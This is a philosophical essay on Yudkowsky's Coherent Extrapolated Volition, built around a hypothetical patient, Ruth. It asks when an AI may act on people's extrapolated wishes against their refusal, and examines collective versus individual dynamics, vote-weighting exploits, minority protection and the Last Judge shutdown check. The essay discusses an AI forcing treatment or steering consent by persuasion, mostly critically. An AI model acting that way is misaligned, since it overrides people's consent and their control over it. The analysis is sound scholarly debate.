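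Sobel raised the stranger possibility that someone who had experienced every possible life might look at an ordinary human life as we look at severe brain damage, and wish it would end. A fully informed Ruth might then advise the actual Ruth to refuse the treatment and die quickly. Rosati questioned why Ruth should listen to such advice at all, since absorbing so much information would change her character, and she may not recognise the resulting person as someone who speaks for her.

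An AI could model many versions of Ruth, each of whom knows some lives well, instead of one all-knowing adviser. If these versions disagreed, the AI would need a way to combine their opinions, so the problem of collective choice would arise within one person.

A more basic objection is that if Ruth's wishes are what make things good for her, it is odd to throw them out in favour of the wishes of somebody who doesn't exist. The best answer is probably that correcting her wishes serves other wishes she already has. Fred wants the diamond, and wants box A only because he thinks the diamond is there, so correcting his guess helps him get what he already wants. The further the corrections go, the harder they are to defend in this way. Ruth wants her doctor to have the facts right, but she may have no wish to be guided by a version of herself who has lived a thousand lives.

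Even if all these problems were solved and the treatment really would be good for Ruth, that alone would not entitle anyone to force it on her. Doctors are often right about what would benefit a patient, but they still need the patient's consent. Railton's theory is about what is good for Lonnie, and it gives nobody the right to force him to drink water. Conversely, a quarantine may be justified even though it does not benefit the person confined. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore needs both an account of what people would want and an argument that the AI may act on it without asking them.

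### When the better-informed selves disagree

There are many ways to inform Ruth, and they could produce different people, so "what Ruth would want if she knew more" may not describe just one person. If she spends her first year of reflection among cheerful, healthy people of 110, she may come to treasure long lives. If she instead spends it with young couples who are waiting for permission to have a child because nobody is dying, she may come to think it selfish to live so long. Both versions of Ruth eventually learn all the same facts, and neither has made an error that the other could point out.

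Yudkowsky expected something like this. He imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asked what AI code Fred's volition would choose. After years of education Fred could write the code, but different possible Freds would write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Yudkowsky would call this divergence "spread". He wanted each person's volition to be extrapolated the way that person wished. But Ruth has probably never thought about whether to meet the old people or the young couples first, and if the AI asks a better-informed Ruth to decide, it has already chosen how to inform her.

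The procedure also has to distinguish good arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as Arbital's example of a rotating spiral pattern that hacks a human brain. The spiral is easy to rule out, but it is harder to say what to do about an argument that convinces Ruth only when she is tired, or only when she hears it before the counterargument.

So there may be no fact about what the ideal Ruth would want, beyond what she would want after each way of informing her. Some choices are still better than others. Ruth can be wrong about whether the treatment causes frailty, and if nearly every reasonable way of informing her led her to accept it, she would have a strong reason to think again. But when different ways of informing her lead to different choices, an AI that picks one of them is making the decision itself. Ruth has a better claim than the AI to pick, because picking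 means deciding what sort of person she will become.

One could go further and hold that an extrapolated wish has no authority over Ruth until she accepts it. On this view, the AI's forecast is advice that she may be foolish to ignore, but it becomes her own wish only when she adopts it. This fits how people treat a friend who says "you'll love it once you're there". We expect him to wait until we agree, even though he may be right.

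The view is hard to apply to people who can't answer, such as a woman in a coma. Requiring Ruth's agreement also protects her only if there are limits on how the AI may obtain it. An AI that can predict which words will persuade her could get her to agree to almost anything, and so overrule her without using force.

### One rule for friends, another for an AI

Under Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers, Fred's informed refusal is final, which comes close to requiring his acceptance. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred was protesting. He accepted some exceptions, such as parents and children, but thought them dangerous.

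Yudkowsky thought the same rule would be disastrous for an AI, and explained why with a story about a genie. Someone gives Fred a genie, and Fred makes a wish that will kill him. The genie tries to explain the danger, but Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back and grant the wish, and it obeys. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him.

The story makes a good case against an AI that obeys every order after giving a warning, but a weaker case for an AI that overrules people. A genie that refuses a fatal wish leaves Fred as he was, free to go home and complain. Ruth has not asked for anything, so the AI has no request to refuse and could protect her only by forcing something on her. But refusal becomes more like force once an AI controls everything people might use. In the Sysop's Solar System, a man whose request the AI refused could not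 get what he wanted from anyone else.

The rule for friends exists because people are bad at predicting what someone else would want if better informed, and because they like to meddle. An AI without these failings could reasonably go further than the rule allows. But it takes evidence to show that a particular AI lacks them, and Ruth has to take somebody's word for it. The AI's confidence that it understands her wouldn't settle the matter, because human meddlers are also sure they understand the people they interfere with.

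Instead of the limit, Yudkowsky gave the AI a rule about *influence*, meaning how much the AI changes the world based on an extrapolated wish. Ruling out one narrow kind of future takes less influence than steering people into a particular one. The AI should therefore need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it should heed warnings from extrapolated selves too distant to give it commands. In the same paper, he demoted the rule from the AI's starting code to a possible feature of a good future. He wrote it for the combined volition of humanity, but the reasoning also applies to a single person.

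Yudkowsky imagined an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we could understand. He thought this would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today.

The odds are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what happens if the forecast is wrong. If the AI protects the cheesecakes and nobody turns out to care about them, people lose some shelf space. If it makes everyone's life revolve around cheesecake and nobody turns out to care, it spoils many lives for no benefit. Protecting the cheesecakes also lets people change their minds later, which they couldn't do if the cheesecakes were gone.

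### Ruth's refusal at three distances

Suppose Ruth refuses the treatment because she thinks it would mean thirty years in a nursing home, but would readily agree if someone explained that it keeps people fit. This is a short-distance extrapolation from what she wants now, so even a cautious human friend may act on it, and the obvious way to do so is to explain. An AI that instead treats her in her sleep because it predicts she would say yes skips a five-minute conversation and loses the chance to discover that it was wrong about her.

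A person might refuse to listen. Yudkowsky described a man, Fred, who believes a diamond is in box A. Fred won't consider that it could be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be outraged to find box A empty. Yudkowsky called this volition muddled. A friend can do little more for Fred than leave open the offer to explain. The AI also has weaker grounds for acting on what Fred would want if better informed, because muddle is supposed to reduce the weight given to an extrapolation of his wishes.

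Suppose Ruth believes that a life should end at about its usual length. After ten years of argument, and of watching friends die who had plans for the following spring, she would find this belief absurd and wonder how she had ever held it. That later view is at medium distance from her present one. Ruth has heard the case against her belief and still disagrees, so a human friend must stop there. The AI may give some weight to what she would think after those ten years, and how much depends on whether that later view counts as a warning or a command.

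She could be giving a command or a warning. "Take the treatment" is a command to do one specific thing. "Don't let yourself die at eighty-five, you'll regret throwing away the rest" is a warning, but following it requires the same injection. Yudkowsky's measure, how wide a range of futures the AI rules out or steers towards, does not clearly settle which it is. Preventing an early death rules out one kind of ending and leaves many kinds of life open, which favours calling it a warning. But the AI would have to intervene inside Ruth's body to act on it, and most people would find it strange to call that prevention.

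The AI could look for options that keep both answers available. If the treatment works as well at eighty as at seventy, the AI can wait ten years and let Ruth change her mind herself. If it works only when started early, waiting will leave the older Ruth without it even if she has come to want it. The AI could ask again each year, or offer a weaker treatment that she can stop at any time. It should not make refusing so tiresome that she gives in. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it, and a daily two-hour interview about her reasons would burden Ruth's refusal in the same way.

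At long distance, a vastly altered Ruth wants her to live to 120 for a reason the present Ruth could not understand, however much it was explained. This is the cheesecake case, and the AI should not treat her on the basis of that wish, though it might be right to stop her from destroying the last supply of the drug.

The rule is harder on her neighbour, who wants the treatment. Suppose his own distant self objects to it, for equally incomprehensible reasons. Under the asymmetry the AI should listen carefully, and it might withhold the drug. He would then grow old and die because of an objection that nobody can explain to him. Heeding the warning is less cautious than it seems, because leaving things as they are kills him. Yudkowsky said that he could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but only if there were a comprehensible reason for doing so. The neighbour could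 ask for at least a comprehensible reason to defer to his distant self before he gives up the drug.

### Choices that bind a later self

The better-informed self discussed so far is imaginary, but a person's actual earlier and later selves can also disagree. In an *advance directive*, a competent person sets out which medical treatment she wants if she later loses the ability to decide. Suppose Ruth writes one at seventy, saying that doctors should not treat her infections if she ever has severe dementia. At eighty-two she has dementia and has forgotten the document. She enjoys music, jam sandwiches and visits from people she no longer recognises. Then she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

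The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow the directive in cases like this. He distinguished the pleasure people take in their experiences from their *critical interests*, which concern whether their life as a whole goes as they think it should. The patient can still enjoy her experiences, but she can no longer form a view about her whole life, so Dworkin argued that the view she formed earlier should take priority.

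Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, answered that healthy people often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that by the time they find out they can't revise the document. The woman in the bed has interests now, whatever the earlier Ruth thought of her, and she is the one who would die.

An AI could try to settle this dispute by extrapolation, asking what Ruth would have written at seventy if she had known how cheerful she would be. Perhaps she was picturing misery and would have torn up the directive. But she may have written it because she did not want her children's last memories of her to be of a stranger, and learning that the stranger would be happy might not have changed her mind. The AI could also start from Ruth as she is now and work out what she would want if she knew more and thought better. That would restore much of what the disease took away, and might simply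 recreate the seventy-year-old Ruth. Arbital ties what is right for a person to her mind "at a single moment in time", so someone would have to choose which moment of Ruth's life to use.

Mill thought the law should not enforce a more drastic attempt to bind a later self, a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. He argued that we respect a man's choices because they are good evidence of what he finds desirable or at least endurable, and because they are an exercise of his freedom. By selling himself, the man gives up all later use of that freedom, and the fact that he remains a slave is no longer evidence of what he wants. Ruth's directive is different because dementia takes away her later choices, and the directive only states what should happen after that.

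A believer's request that an AI punish him if he ever abandons his faith may be closer to the slave's contract. If he does abandon it, he will be a competent adult who has thought about religion and changed his mind, and he will object to the punishment. An AI that follows his present choice would then have to leave him unpunished, while one that lets earlier choices bind later ones would have to punish him.

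Better information might end the conflict. If the faith is true, a fully informed heretic would return to it, leaving nobody to punish. If it is false, a fully informed believer would withdraw his request for punishment. But faith can also rest on loyalty to parents or a community, and no fact settles how loyal a person should be. The believer wishes he were more steadfast and the heretic wishes he were more honest with himself, so making each more like the person he wishes to be would drive them further apart. Yudkowsky's asymmetry at least favours the heretic, because punishment is a specific act and the heretic is the one objecting to it.

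The believer could make the gentler request that the AI keep sceptical books and friends away from him, so that he never loses his faith. He is a competent adult, the request concerns his own life, and nobody will punish him. If the AI succeeds, he will never become the heretic who would have objected.

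## Why did Yudkowsky start from the group and not the individual?

Yudkowsky started from humanity as a whole mainly because he thought the programmers might write bad rules for cases where one person's choices affect another person. Somebody has to write such rules, however much authority people have over their own lives. For example, a believer who asks an AI to keep his sceptical friends away is also asking it to decide where those friends may go.

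In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky asked why an AI shouldn't grant each individual their own wish and let anyone who wants to follow a majority do so. He answered roughly as follows.

1. The programmers may get the rules between individuals wrong, including the rules about who counts as an individual and how far people may affect one another.
2. A collective dynamic can change any of its own rules. If humanity's extrapolated volition favours leaving each person in charge of their own life, the dynamic can replace itself with an individual one.
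3. An individual dynamic cannot rewrite the rules between individuals, because nobody's volition reaches beyond their own life. The programmers' mistakes would therefore last forever.
4. People who don't know which arrangement is right should start with the one they can leave.
5. So the AI should start from the group.

Yudkowsky called the move from collective to individual volition a "one-way hatch", meaning that humanity could not go back. He didn't mind if humanity ended up with individual volition, which he wrote "would make sense as a final dynamic". He objected only to starting there.

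Suppose the programmers decide that a copy of a person's mind is part of that person, like a hand. A man copies himself, and the copy begs him to let it go. Within a century, nearly everyone thinks the copy is a person and the man is its jailer. But in an individual dynamic, the AI consults each person only about their own life, and the rules treat the copy as part of the man's. The copy's wishes don't count, and other people's wishes apply only to their own lives. Since the AI never combines people's wishes, it has no step at which it could correct the rule. In a collective dynamic, the AI would also take other people's horror into account.

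Yudkowsky thought mistakes of this sort were very likely. He complained that everyone else with a plan for AI morality wanted to program in a few great principles, and that none of them had asked what would happen if those principles were wrong. LessWrong's page on CEV gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. They could have avoided ruining the future only by giving the AI a procedure that could go beyond their own values.

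Within two days of writing the paper, Yudkowsky applied the same principle to his own rules. He had wanted the AI to strike something like a political compromise where people disagreed. Then he noticed that compromise is very hard to abolish, because people who want to abolish it must first compromise over how. He decided that people who agreed strongly enough might need to be able to rewrite the whole dynamic at once. This makes the starting point easier to leave, but it also makes new mistakes easier to impose, because a coalition strong enough to correct the programmers' mistake about copies could also make a permanent mistake about Ruth.

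### Infants and injured adults

Yudkowsky thought infants showed how badly starting from the individual could go. An individual dynamic would start from a six-month-old's mind and work out what the baby wants. But in his view, nothing in that mind aims at growing up. The idea that babies should become adults comes from their genes and their parents. An AI that faithfully served the baby's volition might therefore turn it into a "super-infant", with great powers and no adult concerns, and the parents would have no say.

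People with severe brain damage or Alzheimer's disease raise a similar problem, because the damage can destroy the abilities a person would need to want them back. For Ruth at eighty-two, the target of extrapolation could at least be the woman she had been at seventy. But a baby has no earlier self, and more knowledge and faster thinking could turn it into any of many different adults.

Yudkowsky didn't claim to know the right answer. He imagined that the people of the thirty-second century might be used to much stranger minds than super-infants and see no reason to interfere. Humankind might instead define a range of acceptable starting minds and require every other mind to grow into one. A six-year-old would then have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to do next. He treated it as a separate question whether an adult could choose to become six again. He objected that an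 individual dynamic would settle all these questions in advance, by its design alone.

An individual dynamic could treat children as ordinary law does, by giving them guardians. Parents could decide until a certain age, and relatives could decide for adults who have lost their memory. But the designer would then have to say who counts as a parent, when guardianship ends, and whether a guardian may refuse antibiotics for a contented woman with dementia. Yudkowsky expected programmers to get rules of this sort wrong.

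Starting from the group does not entirely avoid the problem, because the group includes babies and the AI still has to extrapolate what they would want. Errors in doing this matter less, though, because children under one make up less than 2% of humanity and adults' wishes for them would easily outweigh the babies' own extrapolated wishes.

That may be the right result for babies, but it is more worrying for other people. Yudkowsky asked whether his readers were sure they didn't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority", which could rescue people who lack the capacity to want rescuing. In one sentence he grouped autistic people with infants, although many autistic people can say what they want and do not want to be rescued. If the process starts from the group, the majority decides who needs help and who merely disagrees. Ruth, who is turning down fifty healthy years, has some reason to worry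 that the majority would decide she needs help.

### Who belongs to the group?

The programmers also have to decide who belongs to the group before the AI can consult it. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed starting with the billions of living humans and letting them decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. LessWrong's page defends this choice on the grounds that if people ought to care about other mammals, extrapolating humanity's volition will reveal that and lead to their protection. If the programmers include mammals from the start, a mistake may be impossible to undo. Extrapolated animals might want very odd things. In the page's example, they outvote humanity and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

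The same reasoning would justify including only the people who build the AI. They too might be wrong to include everyone else, and if including everyone is right, their own extrapolated volitions would lead to that result. The page acknowledges this, and relies on a political reason for stopping at living humans. Unlike other mammals, people whom the AI ignores can protest, withdraw their support or fight over who controls it. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that rivals might all accept. The page leaves out the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, because they can't complain, and the living can always vote to include them.

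But babies can't fight over an AI either, nor can tribes who have never heard of one. The page includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems more like being a jerk than ignoring the dead does. They will also live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence at their exclusion.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret replies that animals will live in that future too. He imagines an AI that extrapolates the values of only the chief executive of the company that built it, or of only men. After ideal reflection, the executive might want to treat everyone else well, but few people would take that chance, because their future would depend on how much he happened to care. If the AI extrapolated only human values, animals would depend on humans in the same way, and factory farming gives little reason for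 confidence that humans would treat them well. Moret would include every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient (able to have good or bad experiences). He adds that if people had drawn the boundary long ago by asking whose exclusion felt unfair, they would have left out many powerless humans.

Moret also wants to include minds that do not exist yet, which is harder. An AI that aimed to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted could meet that goal just by creating enormous numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes. If it made eight trillion minds that wanted only to look at a blue square, they would outnumber humanity by a thousand to one. Moret's AI instead acts at each moment for the beings that already exist, and adds new ones to the group as they appear. The existing members decide which minds to create, knowing that each new mind will then count.

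This stops the AI from packing the electorate, but the members could still do it themselves. A 60% majority afraid of losing its position could create billions of minds that agreed with it and then win every later vote. The Sysop had a similar problem with people who copied themselves to get more of the Solar System.

Moret is not sure anyone should try his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create many of them, and if it failed to recognise their suffering, the result could be worse than if it had never cared about them. Campaigning for animals might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

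Even if only living humans count, the programmers must still decide how much weight to give each one. A commenter on LessWrong's page pointed out that a rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence. If the aim is to stop people fighting over the AI, the natural rule may be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to cause trouble.

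Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky about giving wiser people more weight, since a few of them might have a better vision than everyone else. He replied that the AI could learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgements of wisdom, and that programmers who supplied their own test would be taking over the world by proxy. That is a good reason not to let programmers pick the wise, but programmers who give everyone an equal vote are also supplying a rule of their own.

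### Rovner's objection

When Yudkowsky announced the theory, he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity (the arrival of superintelligence), he would assume the entire human species was okay with it. Christian Rovner did object, and their exchange appears at the end of the 2004 paper.

Two passages made Rovner uncomfortable. In one, Yudkowsky imagined learning that he was in the 5% of humanity whose considered philosophy is pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free everyone. He answered "the hell with it", since this was better than being dead. In the other, he accepted that a large majority might take away a minority's vote.

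Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner's discomfort came from believing that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. But an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and those people may be outnumbered. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was an individual dynamic.

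Rovner agreed that he was probably a pure libertarian. He wasn't sure there was a "right thing" for CEV to do, but he disliked the idea that it could coerce particular people. He said that, as a libertarian, he didn't impose his views on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner asked whether imposing it would mean rewiring people's minds to make them libertarians or making them live in a society where they couldn't force their will on others. He guessed the latter. Yudkowsky said it meant choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf. Rovner thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable.

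His discomfort was reasonable. If an AI stops a man from dragging Ruth to a clinic, the man loses power over Ruth but not over himself. He can still live under a shared law with anyone else who wants one. He can't impose it on people who refuse, but that is a much smaller loss than Ruth would suffer if she were treated by force. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger where people disagree about whose life is at stake. Someone who wants to free the copied man's prisoner isn't trying to run another adult's private life, and a programmer who rules forever that the prisoner is property has imposed an answer on everyone.

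But a programmer who builds a collective dynamic also imposes something nobody voted for. Yudkowsky accepted that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He preferred to start with the collective dynamic on the grounds that humanity could later undo it, but not an individual one. He told Rovner that if people could go from an individual dynamic to a collective one but not back, he would recommend starting with the individual one.

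He then conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion, even if the one-way hatch is real. For a libertarian, the AI wrongs Ruth on the day it forces treatment on her, even if humanity's volition sets everyone free a year later.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point with a parable in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). As Econlib retells it, a slave has a brutal master who gradually becomes kinder. The master cuts the working week to three days, then lets his 10,000 slaves work for wages elsewhere if they give him three-sevenths of what they earn, though he keeps the power to call them back. In Nozick's book, the master eventually lets the slaves decide everything by vote, and Nozick asks at which step the slave became free. Someone who can't find that step won't accept one vote in eight billion as a substitute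 for authority over her own life.

Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that libertarianism is correct. He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest "nonconsensual touch", but had come to think that this would destroy much of human nature, including some of the good parts. People affect one another without permission all the time, for example by falling in love or telling an unwelcome truth. But Mill's rule already allows this, while still forbidding anyone to drug Ruth.

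### Would the group give up its power?

For Yudkowsky's argument to work, there has to be a decent chance, not just a possibility, that a collective dynamic will become an individual one if that is the right thing to do.

People have some reasons to give up collective control over how individuals live. Somebody in the majority on one subject is usually in the minority on another, and a person who expects others to outvote him about religion or how to raise his children may prefer a world in which nobody can. Extrapolation might strengthen this preference, since people who knew more would know better how often majorities have been wrong.

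But some people never expect to lose. The 51% in Cederborg's example agree about everything, so they would also win the vote on whether to keep voting. A more realistic danger is that people would give up power over most subjects but keep it over the few they care about most. They might leave food and clothing to the individual but insist on a common rule about how long people live, which is the choice that matters to Ruth.

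The rule for combining wishes might also give power to someone who has no intention of returning it. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a design called VarAI, which scores every option for every person, rescales each person's scores so that they all have the same variance, and picks the option with the highest total. The rescaling prevents anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers. But if Bob gives the top score to one option and the bottom score to all the others, his scores hardly vary on average, so the rescaling enormously widens the gap between his top choice and the rest.

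With N equally weighted options, Bob's favourite ends up about √N points above every other option. Suppose that each of eight billion other people has at most ten points between their best and worst options. Together they can oppose Bob with at most 80 billion points, so he beats them once N exceeds about 6 × 10²¹. An AI that has to settle 73 yes-or-no questions about the future has more options than that. Bob could then also choose the next dynamic, and he would be unlikely to pick one that took away his power.

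A mistake in a collective dynamic can be as permanent as one in an individual dynamic. In replies to readers of the same post, Cederborg argues that some rule for combining people is unavoidable, because individuals disagree even about how to resolve disagreements. He doesn't think a cleverer AI could find the right rule, because choosing one is not a technical problem with a correct answer. If programmers are likely to make mistakes, that counts against their rules for combining people as well as their rules for separating them.

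Whether the group lets individuals decide their own futures may also depend on the details of the extrapolation. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a 2005 message to the SL4 list, supposes that minds which keep learning settle into one of a few stable outlooks, and that their surroundings influence which one, as they did in Ruth's imagined year of reflection. People might learn to leave one another alone after a century of peace, or to value quarantine after a century of plagues. The AI could choose the outlook that most people reach on average across all plausible environments, but the message expresses strong discomfort with this method.

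Yudkowsky thought that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different endpoints, and he didn't mind as long as each was a nice place to live. He also described how people's direct votes could replace extrapolated volition as they became wiser and their decisions came closer to matching their volitions. But Ruth still wouldn't decide for herself, because she would be subject to what everyone actually wanted instead of what everyone would want if better informed.

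### Could free individuals join together later?

People who govern their own lives can make agreements with one another. Ruth and a million neighbours could each agree to obey a common council, and an AI that respected their choices would enforce the agreement. Much of collective life could be rebuilt through such agreements, so it is too strong to claim that an individual dynamic can never lead to a collective arrangement.

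A rule based on consent can't bind people who refuse it. A man who keeps a tortured copy of himself would be the person least likely to sign a treaty banning the practice. Even without anyone like him, universal agreement is nearly impossible. If each of eight billion people independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone accepted would be about one in 3,000.

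The early United States had this problem on a smaller scale. Under the Articles of Confederation, all thirteen states had to agree before they could change their common rules. When delegates met in 1787 to write a new constitution, Rhode Island sent nobody. The delegates ignored the unanimity rule and decided that the constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it. People couldn't ignore a rule like that if a superintelligence were enforcing it.

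A designer could solve this by adding a way to amend the rules. Each person would govern their own life from the first day, but the rules between individuals could change if, say, 90% of extrapolated volitions agreed. Yudkowsky might say this is still a collective dynamic. Ruth would care more that the AI would leave her untreated unless nearly everyone agreed otherwise.

The designer would still have to decide what the 90% may change. If they can redefine what counts as an individual's own life, they can take any choice away from Ruth. If the designer bars them from deciding what happens to her body, that protection becomes permanent, and so does any mistake in how the designer wrote it.

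But the programmers wouldn't have to write these rules alone. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that Yudkowsky's theory discounts politics before the Singularity. Legislatures and the public could spend years arguing about guardians, copies and shares before anyone switched on the AI. They would still make mistakes, but probably fewer than a small team of programmers would.

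### A small model of the choice

The disagreement is partly about how likely starting with collective choice is to lead to individual self-determination, and vice versa. A simple model can illustrate this.

Let *p* be the chance that the individual arrangement is right. Let *q* be the chance that a collective start reaches the individual arrangement when the individual one is right, and *r* the chance that an individual start reaches a collective arrangement when a collective one is right. Assume that a start already in the right arrangement stays there, and that getting stuck in either wrong arrangement is a loss of 1. The expected loss is then *p*(1 − *q*) for a collective start and (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) for an individual start.

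| *p* | *q* | *r* | Loss from a collective start | Loss from an individual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The top row is close to Yudkowsky's view, in which the group readily gives up its power and individuals can never join together. Under those assumptions, starting from the group is ten times safer. In the bottom row, the group holds on to its power but individuals have a workable way to amend their rules, so starting from the individual is better.

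When *p* is 0.5, the better starting point depends only on whether *q* is larger than *r*. If *r* is zero and *q* is not, starting from the group is better at even odds, however small *q* is. To start from the individual arrangement, a person would then need a confidence in it, *p*, above 1/(2 − *q*), which is about 91% if *q* is 0.9 and 59% if *q* is 0.3.

The result also depends on assuming that being stuck under a bad collective rule is as bad as being stuck under a bad individual one. If it were ten times worse, the two losses in the top row would be equal. It isn't obvious which is worse. A bad collective rule can interfere in everyone's life, but a bad individual rule may leave prisoners whom nobody is allowed to rescue.

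The model also understates the loss from the collective start because it leaves out the risk that a group switches to an individual arrangement when it shouldn't. On Yudkowsky's account, the group could never switch back. If there is a 20% chance of this whenever the collective arrangement is right, the collective start's loss rises by 0.1 in both rows, which doesn't change which start is better in either case.

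Rovner could object that the model counts only where humanity ends up and ignores everyone the AI coerces along the way. Even if *q* were 1, a libertarian would still count that coercion as a loss.

A designer can also change the odds by choosing a starting point between these two. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests an AI that takes its goals from everyone but ignores most preferences about a particular person, Steve, unless Steve approves of counting them. The group could still correct bad rules, but the AI would ignore anyone's wish to see Steve suffer. Cederborg makes an exception for preferences that express concern for Steve's well-being. This would leave Ruth with much less protection, since most people who want her to have the treatment want it for her own good.

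## What protects a person from the group's extrapolated wishes?

Yudkowsky knew that a collective dynamic could harm a minority. In the 2004 paper he asked what would happen if only 20% of humanity were kind, or would become kind under extrapolation, while the other 80% cared only about themselves. The 80% would not vote to send themselves to hell, but they might let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, including to create and torture innocent minds, because such a rule would not harm the 80%. Yudkowsky thought they might also rewrite the procedure to count only themselves, or make sure the 20% grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility".

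The Sysop described in 2001 would have blocked the torture whatever anyone voted for. Under CEV, the victims would not exist until after the vote, so they would depend on the goodwill of people who already existed.

A billion computer owners can all want permission to mistreat the minds on their own machines. These wishes don't conflict, so they would not cancel out the way selfish wishes do when people compete for the Solar System.

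### Reasons to expect a kind majority

Yudkowsky hoped that hatred would cancel out even if selfishness did not. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

This protection works best when two hostile groups are about the same size. It does little for a small group that nearly everyone else despises, because the majority's hatred is all directed at that group, which can't hate back hard enough to cancel it.

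Yudkowsky also answered people who thought the rest of humanity too rotten to trust. He argued that anyone disgusted by a cruel future is judging it by a standard that is part of a human mind, and that CEV would work from the part of people that feels this disgust. He saw no need for the programmers to extrapolate only people's compassion and not their hatred, because people's preference for compassion would enter through their wish to be better people.

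So a cruel population that was ashamed of its cruelty might still produce a kind future. But this does not help if the 80% feel no shame. The wish to be better seemed universal to Yudkowsky, though he called his evidence for this worthless.

### Can a determined minority block a majority?

A minority might protect itself by caring more than the majority does. Yudkowsky gave no formula for how a firm wish of 10% of humanity could offset a muddled wish of 60%. Suppose the AI multiplies each side's percentage by how strongly its members feel and how clear their wishes are. If the 60% score 1 for strength and one-half for clarity, the result is 30. If the 10% score 4 for strength and 1 for clarity, the result is 40, and the majority's plan fails. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to counter agreement than to create it, so the 10% could stop a plan even if they had too little support to carry out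 one of their own.

LessWrong's page on CEV argues that once a superintelligence can give people nearly anything, most of them would gain little from hurting animals. A small number of people who strongly object should then be able to prevent it without first seizing control of the AI.

Strength of feeling can also help the majority. The page describes a possible future in which 90% of people enjoy being god-emperors over artificial slaves so much that they outweigh even a passionate minority. Ruth is only one person. To block her forced treatment, about 10% of humanity, or 800 million people, would have to feel strongly about what happens to strangers who refuse medicine.

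When Yudkowsky changed his mind about compromise, he also stopped relying on these weighting rules at the start of the process, when a minority needs them most. He would allow them in the starting code only if they didn't make it too hard to reach better rules. The 20% might therefore be able to block cruel decisions only if the 80% had already agreed to let them.

### Why not write in a Bill of Rights?

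A designer could forbid certain outcomes, whatever people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be. Rovner's discomfort suggested a limit of this kind. Yudkowsky replied that if he began writing a Bill of Rights into the AI, he would be taking over the world.

Yudkowsky tested such ideas by imagining that al-Qaeda was building the AI. In his scenario, the programmers are skilled, cautious and sincerely afraid of ruining the future through their own error. One of them suggests working out what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, and then following it themselves. He would never agree to implement the Qur'an, but they could advise him not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in his extrapolation. Yudkowsky tried to follow the advice that he and the terrorists could both give. If he added his favourite rights to the AI, he could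 not object when they added theirs.

The test rules out any right that only one team would accept, but some rights may pass. Each team has good reason to fear what the other would do with unlimited power, so each might gladly advise the other to build an AI that never tortures anyone.

Yudkowsky also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. A mistaken right could do serious harm. For example, a right to do as one likes with one's property would protect someone who tortures minds running on their computer.

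He also objected that lists of moral principles leave things out. If people have hundreds of drives and the programmers copy only ten into the AI, it will sacrifice all the others to satisfy those ten. This is a good argument against using a list as the AI's goal, but it is much weaker against a Bill of Rights, which only limits how the AI may pursue its goal. If the bill omits a right, people are no worse off than they would be with no bill.

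Yudkowsky guessed that the procedure humanity chose to replace CEV would contain a Bill of Rights, perhaps one that bound every later system even if people changed their minds. He also predicted that the majority would later say he should never have put those rights to a vote. He left those rights out of the initial dynamic because, he wrote, "I am not that wise".

If his guess is right, leaving out the rights does little lasting harm, since the group soon adopts them itself. But the main danger is an unkind majority, because in the 80/20 case people get rights only if the 80% choose to grant them.

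### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky wrote that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In his view, programmers who adjusted a running CEV to get a result they preferred would be taking over the world, but nobody could oblige them to run it. They could shut it down, vote on shutting it down, or leave the decision to a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person they chose, who would inspect the predicted outcome once and could only approve it or stop it. Once the judge approved and the AI could no longer be stopped, neither the judge nor the programmers would have any special power over it.

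The judge's task is hard because a good future might look appalling. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to this. He thought something in the distant future was guaranteed to horrify us too, even if things went well. His judge might see weeping parents whose infants have become something other than human, read a wise philosophical defence of the change, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI.

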